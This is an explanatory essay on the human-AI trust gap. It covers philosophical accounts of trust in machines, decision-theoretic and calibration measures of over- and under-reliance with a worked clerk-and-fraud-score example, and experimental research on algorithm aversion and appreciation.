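# The human-AI trust gap: judging when trust in algorithms is due

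## What the human-AI trust gap is

Hospitals, banks, courts and government offices use automated decision tools, which is software that decides cases such as loan applications and tax returns, or advises the people who decide them. Some of these tools do their task better than the staff who use them, and some do it worse. The human-AI trust gap is the lack of a common language and methods for telling which tools deserve trust, and for which tasks.

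The term comes from Orly Lobel, a legal scholar at the University of San Diego. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), she argued that American and European lawmakers attend almost only to the harms of AI and rarely weigh them against its benefits. She says people already know that automation carries risks but lack a shared taxonomy, or set of categories, for comparing its tradeoffs. For example, a tool might decide more consistently than a caseworker but need far more personal data to do so. Lobel defined the trust gap in almost the same words there and in *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog that year, writing in both that we lack shared literature and methods to understand "when trust is given and when trust is due".

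That phrase joins two questions. Psychologists can study when people give trust by asking them or watching what they do. Whether trust is due depends on the tool, the task and the organisation that runs it, and asking users will not reveal it. A hospital may test a diagnostic program carefully and reach a sound verdict, but Lobel's complaint is that the hospital, its regulator and its patients have no common terms for stating that verdict or comparing it with the verdict on another tool.

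Lobel says that her trust gap exists whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. The term suggests only low public confidence, which she also discusses, citing a 2022 Pew survey on Americans' fear of AI. But a country with high trust could still have the gap. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic review in which average trust in AI ran from 47.39 out of 100 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia. If the tax offices of both countries bought the same program for choosing which returns to audit, nobody could say whether Malaysians were too confident or Spaniards too wary without first agreeing how to weigh the honest taxpayers it wrongly flags against the evaders it catches. Closing Lobel's gap might even lower trust, if the agreed methods showed that the program was poor.

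Her claim that the literature is missing needs some qualification. Partnership on AI's *Human-AI Collaboration Trust Literature Review* examined 78 research articles from several disciplines and found that they defined AI inconsistently or not at all, which made their findings hard to compare. Most also assumed that more trust is better. The collection was small and made up of articles that contributors submitted, so it is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. Research on when people trust AI has since grown a great deal, and the systematic review that supplied the country scores covered more than 500 studies in 62 countries. Yet Everett and colleagues still find that competing meanings of "trust" hold the field back, and that evidence about when people trust AI does not establish how much they *should*. Of Lobel's two questions, the one about when trust is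 due remains the more neglected.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Everett and colleagues report that one of the most cited definitions in AI research describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output, whatever one thinks of the tool. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the tool, and of those who run it, that would justify trust for the task at hand, such as accuracy, safety, or an office that corrects its mistakes.

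A person can rely on a tool without trusting it. A clerk in a benefits office may have seen a fraud score go wrong and think poorly of it, but still stop the payments it flags because her manager requires it and she would otherwise lose her job. An auditor who counted how often she followed the score would find near-perfect agreement, and could easily mistake it for trust. The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes a similar case, in which someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop and customers keep buying there, with suspicion and anxiety, because they have nowhere else to go.

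People can also trust an AI system without relying on it. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. They also describe a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either, so a survey of their attitudes would have given a different impression from a record of their behaviour.

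Lobel's article sometimes conflates trust with reliance. As evidence that people trust AI in medicine, Lobel cites a study of more than 306,000 insulin dose decisions by diabetes patients. The patients used an automated dose calculator less as the day wore on, and she suggests that tired people may be more prone to irrational distrust. But usage records measure reliance. A tired patient may skip the calculator because entering the numbers is a chore, even if she trusts it as much as she did that morning.

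Trustworthiness can differ from both. People form impressions of a system from limited cues, so a good tool may look unreliable and a bad one may look sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, from *well-grounded* trust, whose object really is trustworthy. A clerk who reads a careful-looking but mistaken test report may have justified trust in a bad tool. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe the opposite case, in which a joker has spread so much misleading evidence about a perfectly trustworthy person that nobody ought to trust that person. Due trust is the amount that a tool's actual properties justify, so it is closer to the well-grounded kind. Users can't observe those properties directly, so the kind of methods Lobel wants would have to produce evidence that tracks them.

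Trustworthiness also depends on the task, so no one can say whether an AI is trustworthy without specifying what it is trusted to do. Baier analysed trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and C matters as much when B is software as when B is a person. Kelp and Simion discuss YouTube's recommendation system, which might be as trustworthy as possible at keeping people watching but not trustworthy at all at preventing belief in conspiracy theories.

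### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think Lobel is wrong to speak of trust at all here, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust. Their argument starts from Baier's account of what trust adds to reliance. She wrote that people who trust someone depend on that person's good will and accept that he or she could harm them. Trust therefore leaves room for betrayal, while mere reliance can lead only to disappointment. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

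*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this to AI by listing five conditions for A to trust B to do something. A must have confidence in B, believe B is competent, be vulnerable to B's actions, be liable to feel betrayed if B fails, and expect B to act from a suitable motive, such as good will towards A or a commitment to what B owes A. Ryan grants that AI can meet the first three conditions but argues that it fails the last two, since it feels nothing towards the people who depend on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. AI does satisfy a less demanding account, on which trust is only a rational prediction that B will perform, but Ryan replies that this is just reliance. He cites the philosopher Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while his wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse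 the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do otherwise.

Ryan also argues that calling software trustworthy draws attention away from the companies that built and sold it. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, makes this her main point. She defines trust as a relation between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises, and concludes that no one can trust AI and no one should need to. In her view, engineers can build a system so that its owners know how likely it is to perform its assigned task, and can keep records that show who did what if it causes damage. Courts and regulators can then hold the people behind it to account, as they do with banks.

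Kelp and Simion defend the opposite view. They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that artefacts have something close enough to obligations because they have functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work. Similarly, a navigation device should give accurate routes when it is working normally in a car. The more strongly a machine is disposed to do what it should, the more trustworthy it is, whether or not it has good will.

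The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives an example that separates betrayal from disappointment. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His officemates may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them sandwiches, so they have no reason to feel betrayed if he comes without any. If betrayal differs from disappointment only in that it involves breaking a norm rather than a pattern, then it is a betrayal, and not just a disappointment, when a diagnostic program misses tumours it was built to find.

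The disagreement is about what betrayal requires. For Ryan, only an agent who could have chosen to honour the trust can betray it, so no existing program qualifies. For Kelp and Simion, it can be enough that a standard applied and the program fell short of it. They also point out that people ordinarily talk of trusting their cars, and Everett and colleagues mention a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is good evidence of how people regard AI but weak evidence that they are right to regard it that way, and Everett and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Critics of Baier's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, object that even between humans, people trust strangers without presuming any good will in them.

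We can keep the word "trust" without settling any of this by applying it to the people and institutions behind the tool. Ryan himself allows this. Someone who bids in an eBay auction relies on the website to function and on its algorithms to show related products, but trusts the company, or its staff, to deal with fraud and keep the process fair. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose guidelines Ryan criticises, named designers and organisations as objects of trust alongside the technology. He objects only to including the technology.

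This reply suits public agencies well, because most people affected by an automated decision never see the tool. A claimant who loses her benefit deals with an office, and she can reasonably ask whether the office tested the score and will review her case. Researchers have given little attention to people in her position. Partnership on AI found institutional trust under-represented in its collection, although ordinary users may have little else to rely on, because they seldom know enough to assess a particular system.

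However, trusting the institution does not follow from trusting its parts. The philosopher Fei Song proposed trusting the whole network around an AI system if its human members are trustworthy and its machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that such a network may still commit systemic injustice against a group, even if every member acts in good faith and every machine works as designed. I see no easy answer to this objection.

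For Lobel's purposes, much of the dispute is about words. A reader who agrees with Ryan can replace Lobel's "trust" with "reliance" and will still need to know when reliance is due. Bryson's assurance that we can know how likely a system is to do its task holds only where someone has measured that likelihood in terms others can check. The philosophers add that a method for judging when trust is due must examine more than the software. An accurate score should not count as trustworthy for deciding who gets a benefit if the office using it ignores appeals.

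### The behavioural background and the "Goldilocks" aim

Lobel came to the subject from behavioural law, which uses experiments on how people make decisions, including their biases, to design rules. Much of the research on trust in algorithms comes from business schools, especially from marketing, where researchers usually study whether customers will accept automated recommendations. Lobel observes that behavioural research in general first focused on marketing and consumers and only later reached policymakers. She expects research on humans and AI to follow the same path, and wants governments to start running such studies for their own purposes.

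Lobel describes biases that can make people trust algorithms too little or too much. People tend to accept familiar risks and fear new ones, favour the status quo, and feel losses more than forgone gains, all of which count against a new tool. She quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that AI's mistakes look "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil". But a tool's technical look can also make results that rest on human choices seem more precise than they are. Lobel calls excessive deference to algorithms "algorithmic adoration".

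Lobel wants a "Goldilocks appreciation of technology", with trust and scepticism in the right mix, "based on accurate assessments and acceptable trade-offs". Tests can establish accuracy, at least in principle, but whether a trade-off is acceptable is a value judgement, so two people who agree on every error rate may still disagree about it. Lobel accepts that some people want a human decision-maker for moral reasons that have nothing to do with results. She asks them to say so openly and to state how much accuracy or fairness they would have society give up.

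The definition of the gap covers both too much trust and too little, but Lobel's programme focuses more on too little. She wants public policy to build trust in the most promising technologies, and the article's abstract mentions mitigating "irrational aversion to automation" without a matching phrase about excessive faith. Yet calling an aversion irrational requires knowing how much trust the tool was due, and she says we have no shared way of working that out. The economist Richard Thaler, whom she also quotes, complains of people who will not hand over tasks that simple models "perform demonstrably better than humans". Where someone has demonstrated this on the same task, the charge of irrationality has some basis. But when a clerk doubts an untested fraud score, nobody can yet say whether she is biased or just careful.

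## Over-trust and under-trust as two errors against one standard

To tell whether that clerk is biased or just careful, we need a standard that could show both that she trusts the fraud score too little and that a colleague trusts it too much. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, have worked on one since the 1980s. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes how users of early computerised decision aids accepted plainly wrong advice, at a time of growing concern about the safety of nuclear power plants. It also mentions accidents, including one on the railway at Baltimore, in which operators trusted their control systems too little.

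Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of how people come to trust decision aids judges over-trust and under-trust by the same standard. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, summarises that standard as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs. A designer who accepts this can't simply try to raise trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods Muir proposed instead, such as making a machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive and helping users decide which tasks to hand over.

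Ten years later Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named the matching behaviours, and researchers still use their terms. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without proper regard for the people who must work with the result. For example, an office commits abuse when it installs a bad fraud score and orders its clerks to follow it.

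In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that over-trust leads to misuse of automation, and that under-trust, which they call distrust, leads to disuse. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of the automation. The link between trust and use is loose, because workload and self-confidence also affect what people do.

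### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, one of three terms Lee and See use to describe how well trust fits a tool, is the correspondence between a person's trust and the tool's capabilities. Their graph has capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, over-trust above it and under-trust below. A clerk who believes a fraud score is right nine times in ten, when it is right seven times in ten, is above the diagonal.

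Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the clerk uses two scores, one right in 95% of cases and the other in 60%, and she expects them to be right in 80% and 75%. Her average expectation matches their average accuracy exactly. But she sees little difference between a very good tool and a poor one, so she will follow the poor one too often and the good one not often enough.

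Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the tool or moment in time. If the clerk's trust has high functional specificity, she trusts the score to catch duplicate applications, which it does well, but doubts it on undeclared income, which it detects poorly. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it drops in the weeks after the benefit rules change, while the score still reflects the old rules, and recovers once the supplier has updated the score.

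A person can therefore have the right amount of trust overall and the wrong amount in nearly every case. Making people's trust more accurate also may not change their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

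### When following a tool is due

The diagonal on Lee and See's graph requires trust and capability to be measured in the same unit, and nobody knows how many points on a trust questionnaire an accuracy of 80% deserves. Decision theory avoids this problem by comparing actions. Following a tool is warranted on a given case when the expected loss is lower than from acting on one's own judgement. An action's expected loss is the loss from each mistake it could lead to, multiplied by the probability of that mistake and added up. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same rule in terms of gains. Their ideal decision-maker picks whichever recommendation, her own or the tool's, has the higher expected payoff given everything she can see.

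Under this rule, whether people should rely on a tool depends on how it compares with their own judgment. If all mistakes are equally serious and the case offers no other useful information, a trainee who is right 60% of the time should follow a tool that is right 70% of the time, but an expert who is right 80% of the time should not.

Costs matter as much as accuracy, which is easiest to see with an alarm. Suppose the score flags a claim, and let p be the probability that the claim is fraudulent, given the flag and whatever else the clerk knows. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, counting a correct decision as costing nothing. If she acts on the flag, she is wrong when the claim is honest, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If she ignores it, she is wrong when the claim is fraudulent, so her expected loss is p × M. Acting is better when (1 − p) × F is less than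 p × M. Rearranging gives:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Two offices may therefore be right to treat the same flag differently. One office might respond to a flag with a short phone call, so that a false alarm does only a ninth as much harm as a missed fraud. Another might stop payment at once, and its managers might consider cutting off an honest claimant as bad as paying a dishonest one. If a flagged claim has a 0.3 probability of fraud, the first office should act and the second should not. An inspector who found that the first office acted on far more flags could not infer that its staff were too trusting.

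The rule also distinguishes good decisions from lucky ones. When p is 0.3, seven out of ten of the first office's calls will reach honest people, but those calls are still the right decision. Researchers usually define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that definition the office over-relied on all seven calls, because its decisions are compared with those of someone who already knew the answers.

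### Over-reliance and under-reliance in 100 cases

A numerical example makes it easier to see how the two errors interact. Suppose a clerk judges whether each of 100 claims is fraudulent or honest, sees the tool's verdict, and then makes a final decision. Accepting a fraudulent claim is as bad as rejecting an honest one. The clerk's first judgement and the tool's verdict are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the tool is right in 20, and only the clerk in 10. The tool alone would get 80 right and the clerk alone 70.

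She and the tool disagree in 30 cases, and her final score depends on which verdict she chooses in those. If she always follows the tool, she gets 80. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 60 + 20 + 10 = 90. She can't do better than that by choosing between the two verdicts, because both are wrong in the remaining 10 cases.

Suppose she cannot tell, and follows the tool in half of each kind of disagreement. She gains 10 of the 20 cases where only the tool is right and keeps 5 of the 10 where only she is right, for a total of 75. If she follows it in 80% of each kind, she gains 16 and keeps 2, for a total of 78.

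| What the clerk does when they disagree | Correct out of 100 | Over-reliance errors | Under-reliance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the tool | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows it in half of each kind | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Follows it in 80% of each kind | 78 | 8 | 4 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 90 | 0 | 0 |

At the 50% rate she makes both errors, so neither "over-truster" nor "under-truster" alone describes her. Raising the rate to 80% improves her score by 3 but increases her over-reliance errors from 5 to 8. Her score improves only because the tool is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, not because she has become better at spotting its mistakes. If the tool had been right in one-third, the same change would have lowered her score.

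### Measuring appropriate reliance

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish over-trust from under-trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring the two errors separately. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the person began with a wrong answer and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept the right answer, counting only cases where the person began with it and the tool was wrong.

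The clerk who follows the tool half the time scores 0.5 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. If she follows it 80% of the time, she scores 0.8 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and if she always follows it, she scores 1 and 0. As long as she cannot tell good advice from bad, the two scores add up to 1 however often she follows the tool, so raising one lowers the other. A sum above 1 means she can tell them apart to some extent, and a sum of 2 means she does so perfectly.

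Real interventions can produce the same trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples led to relative AI reliance between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The effects point in opposite directions, though both ranges are wide enough that the true effects may be tiny. An overall score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice drawn from several kinds of data, explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They may just have followed the tool more often, as the clerk did when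 she went from 75 to 78.

Many researchers use an older, cruder measure that counts any wrong final answer matching the tool's as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used this measure, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two asked whether the tool's influence helped or harmed the decision. On the older measure, the clerk who follows the tool half the time has 15 over-reliance errors instead of 5, because it includes the 10 cases in which she and the tool were both wrong from the start. A clerk who never changed her mind for the tool would still have 10.

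Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of agreement for this reason. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when a person's first decision already matches the advice, we can't tell from the result whether they relied on it. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less carefully when they agreed with its conclusion. Some of the 10 shared mistakes could be cases in which the clerk would have looked again if the tool had not reassured her. Schemmer and colleagues' measures cannot detect these cases.

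The measures also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. This is easy to collect in a laboratory, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so. In an office where the fraud score appears at the top of the file, no such record exists, so an auditor could compare final decisions with the score but could not calculate either measure.

Guo and colleagues go further and ask how much each error hurts performance. They begin with a contradiction in how researchers usually describe reliance. When a person working with a tool does worse than the tool alone, researchers tend to say the person under-relied on it, since always following it would have been better. But when researchers look at the individual mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

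They solve this by defining a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They then imagine someone who must follow the tool exactly as often as the real person did, but who chooses the best cases for doing so. *Reliance loss* is the gap between the ideal score and this constrained score, the loss from following the tool too often or too seldom. *Discrimination loss* is the gap between the constrained score and the person's actual score, the loss from following the tool in the wrong cases.

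If the files contain enough clues for an ideal clerk to score 90, she would follow the tool in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is two-thirds. The clerk who follows it in half of each kind of disagreement does so 15 times. She would have scored 60 + 15 + 10 = 85 if she had chosen those 15 perfectly, but she scored 75. Her reliance loss is therefore 90 − 85 = 5 points, and her discrimination loss is 85 − 75 = 10. At the 80% rate she follows the tool 24 times. The best possible score at that rate is 60 + 20 + 6 = 86, and she scored 78, so she has 4 points of reliance loss and 8 of discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gain available from combining person and tool, which here is 90 − 80 = 10.) She follows the tool too rarely at the first rate and too often at the second, but at both rates most of her loss comes from picking the wrong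 cases.

We can't tell whether a clerk relies on the tool too much or too little without knowing whether she could have spotted its errors. If nothing in the files indicates when the tool is wrong, the ideal clerk should always follow it, because it is right in two out of three disagreements. The appropriate reliance level is then 100%, so a clerk who follows the tool 80% of the time is under-relying on it, even though she still makes 8 over-reliance errors by Schemmer and colleagues' count.

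Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. They suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If they are right, a warning to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference, and participants needed help recognising the questions it was likely to get wrong.

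In another of the experiments, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction that a defendant would be arrested again. Their predictions did not follow consistently from their probabilities. Someone applying the threshold rule would always say yes above a certain probability and no below it, so people evidently don't apply the rule by instinct, even when they have stated the probability.

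The discrimination losses may be overstated. When every case is unique, as with a long text, researchers cannot observe how often the tool is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main estimates assume an ideal decision-maker who has learned the answers from the data, a standard that no one may be able to meet. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and used a less demanding standard.

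### Disputes over the standard

Much of the research on calibration still measures trust with questionnaires, and recent papers give reasons to doubt this method. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a tool appropriately.

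Beltrão and colleagues' own study has a more basic problem, which is that they suggest what levels of trust are too high or too low without having measured how well the systems work. They surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about either police facial recognition or payment by face scan, and used the answers to work out which questionnaire scores correspond to phrases such as "I mostly trust it". They suggest that trust should generally be moderate to high, that the top answer, complete trust, may indicate over-trust, and that the lowest answers represent under-trust. But by Muir's definition, a score can be judged too high or too low only by comparison with the system's performance. If a facial recognition system often picked out the wrong person, someone who mostly distrusted it would be well calibrated. Beltrão and colleagues do say that the scores need interpreting in context,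 but the context that matters for this purpose is the system's record.

Trust and distrust may not lie on one scale. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in complex work such as military operations, points to evidence that distrust is related to trust but separate from it, and that a person can hold both attitudes at once. For example, an operator may think a system is very accurate and also suspect that someone has hacked it. When highly reliable automation fails, people's trust ratings tend to split into two clusters instead of shifting together. The report's working hypothesis is that actively suspecting a teammate is a different frame of mind from looking for reasons to trust one.

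If this is right, Lee and See's graph is too simple to describe the mind, and a questionnaire that runs from distrust to trust will merge two things that need different remedies. Accuracy figures may reassure a clerk who thinks the fraud score is inaccurate, but they won't help one who suspects that her managers tuned it to cut spending. The decision rule is less affected, because she still either acts on the flag or doesn't. Her suspicion affects the rule through p, the probability that this flag is correct.

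She may still have no way of knowing p. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of 15 skin images, each with an AI program's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was, but they struggled to keep the three apart. Their judgements did not move closer to the program's actual performance over the series. Of the introductions tested, only the one explaining the program's limitations, for example that rotating or blurring an image could change the result, reliably affected calibration, and only on the ratings of individual cases.

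The participants never learned the true diagnoses, so they unsurprisingly learned little from experience. This makes the study a fair model of many real users, who also don't find out whether they were right. A benefits clerk who stops a payment, for example, may never hear whether the claimant was honest. Poor calibration therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning, since the person may have reasoned sensibly from little evidence. Lee and See's standard is useful to researchers or regulators who know the outcomes, but users who don't know them can't apply it.

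Even perfect calibration may not improve decisions. The National Academies cite conflicting experimental results and note that calibration makes no difference when a person and a tool perform very similarly on the same cases. If the clerk and the tool had made all their mistakes on the same claims among the 100, they would never have disagreed, and her trust in the tool could not have affected any decision. The committee adds that it can be right to rely on a tool that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. The decision rule allows for this if the expected loss of doing the task oneself includes the other work left undone. Experiments that score only the participant's assigned task leave out that part of the loss.

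Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, using the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. A decision-support tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measures this was appropriate reliance, because the tool was right and the hiker relied on it.

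Benk and Sokol argue that calibration rests on three assumptions: that somebody can say whether the tool's output is correct, that the reference point for judging it stays stable, and that the goals and options are fixed in advance. These assumptions hold for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which all the possible states and consequences can be listed. In large-world problems no such list is possible, and the AI may even change what the user wants, which shifts the benchmark during the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* raises the related difficulty that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. Nobody could draw up the 100-case table for a tool that advises people on whether to leave their marriage. Benk and Sokol think Guo and colleagues' framework works well only because it assumes that someone has already defined the decision problem.

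Lee and See's older vocabulary covers part of the hiker's trouble. The tool was trustworthy about distance, but the hiker relied on it for safety, which they would call a failure of functional specificity. However, a person can make that diagnosis only after realising that safety is the question, and Benk and Sokol argue that working out the question is often the hard part. They propose that AI should also help people decide what their goals and alternatives are. They offer no way to measure success at this and admit that it would be difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice successful however sound the reasoning behind it. Even with such help, a hiker who asks an AI which goals to consider must still decide how far to trust its answer.

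Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is valuable for well-specified problems, and many automated decision tools in government address problems that seem well specified. For example, a claim is either fraudulent or not, and an office can check a sample to find out. The office still has to decide how to weigh false alarms against misses, and whether fraud is the right thing to look for. If many flagged claims turn out to be honest mistakes on a confusing form, rewriting the form may do more good than improving how well clerks follow the score.

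## When people rely on algorithms too little and too much

In experiments, some people have rejected a program that forecast better than they did, and others have followed a machine they had just seen fail. Four papers published between 2015 and 2019 started much of the debate, and at first they seem to contradict one another.

### The founding experiments

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" with their 2015 paper of that name. In five studies, they asked people to stake a reward on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human (in most of the studies, themselves). One task was to predict how well business students would do, based on their applications. Before choosing, participants saw how the model's forecasts turned out, how the human's did, both, or neither. The model was more accurate than the humans but still made mistakes,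 and people who had seen it perform were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and his colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants made a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Someone who guessed 150 pounds, was told 170 and settled on 160 gave the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward it. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among people who made forecasts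 for a living, who used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann compared people's trust in algorithms across tasks, using four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. People trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as dating advice, than for tasks that seemed objective, such as financial advice. Presenting a task as more objective made people more willing to use an algorithm for it.

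In an emergency staged by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), a robot guided each participant to a meeting room before smoke filled the corridor. The robot then pointed participants to an exit other than the one they had come in by. All 26 followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Even with so few people, this suggests that at least about 85% of similar people would do the same. It is less certain that the result applies outside the laboratory, since participants may have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into a fire.

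### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because participants compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Most of Dietvorst's participants had to choose between a model's judgment and their own, while most of Logg's weighed an algorithm's advice against another person's. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, note that even in studies where people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human expert's, a large majority gave their own evaluation the most weight. A clerk might give her own opinion 60% of the weight, the fraud score 25% and a colleague's view 15%. An experimenter would report algorithm appreciation if he compared the score's weight with that of the colleague's view, but aversion if he compared it with that of the clerk's own opinion.

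Seeing an algorithm make mistakes also affects how much people rely on it. Logg's participants generally received advice without learning how good it was, whereas Dietvorst's had seen the model make mistakes. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when people see an algorithm get something wrong, especially on a task they consider easy. Robinette's study is an exception, because the half of participants who had seen the robot fail still followed it. They had little time to think and no human guide to follow instead.

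Expertise usually makes people rely on algorithms less, which is not a mistake when the expert is more accurate than the tool. The professionals in Logg's study relied on algorithmic advice too little, because it would have improved their forecasts.

Researchers have studied the type of task most systematically. In 2025 Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues published *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* in *Psychological Bulletin*, a meta-analysis (a statistical synthesis) that covered 163 earlier studies, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu explains that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the decision doesn't need to be personalised. If either condition fails, they prefer a human. This would explain why someone might accept a program's stock forecast but refuse its diagnosis, even if she thinks it diagnoses better than her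 doctor, because she wants someone to consider her particular case. Both conditions depend on people's beliefs about the AI and the task, which may be wrong.

Averages across all tasks are less informative. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people in two decades of consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to a human would be more favourable than a random response to an AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. Zehnle and her co-authors add that the aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 results from over 119,000 people and found that acceptance varied with factors including the AI's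 capability, its role and how human it seemed.

Economists have reached a similar view from experiments, most of which pay people according to their choices. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveyed work from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally appreciative of them. He adds that sharing personal data doesn't reliably indicate trust, because people share more when competing with their peers.

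### Automation bias in public offices

Automation bias means following automated output instead of checking it against other information. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, mostly in aviation and healthcare. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. There was little comparable evidence about officials before *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), which reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants.

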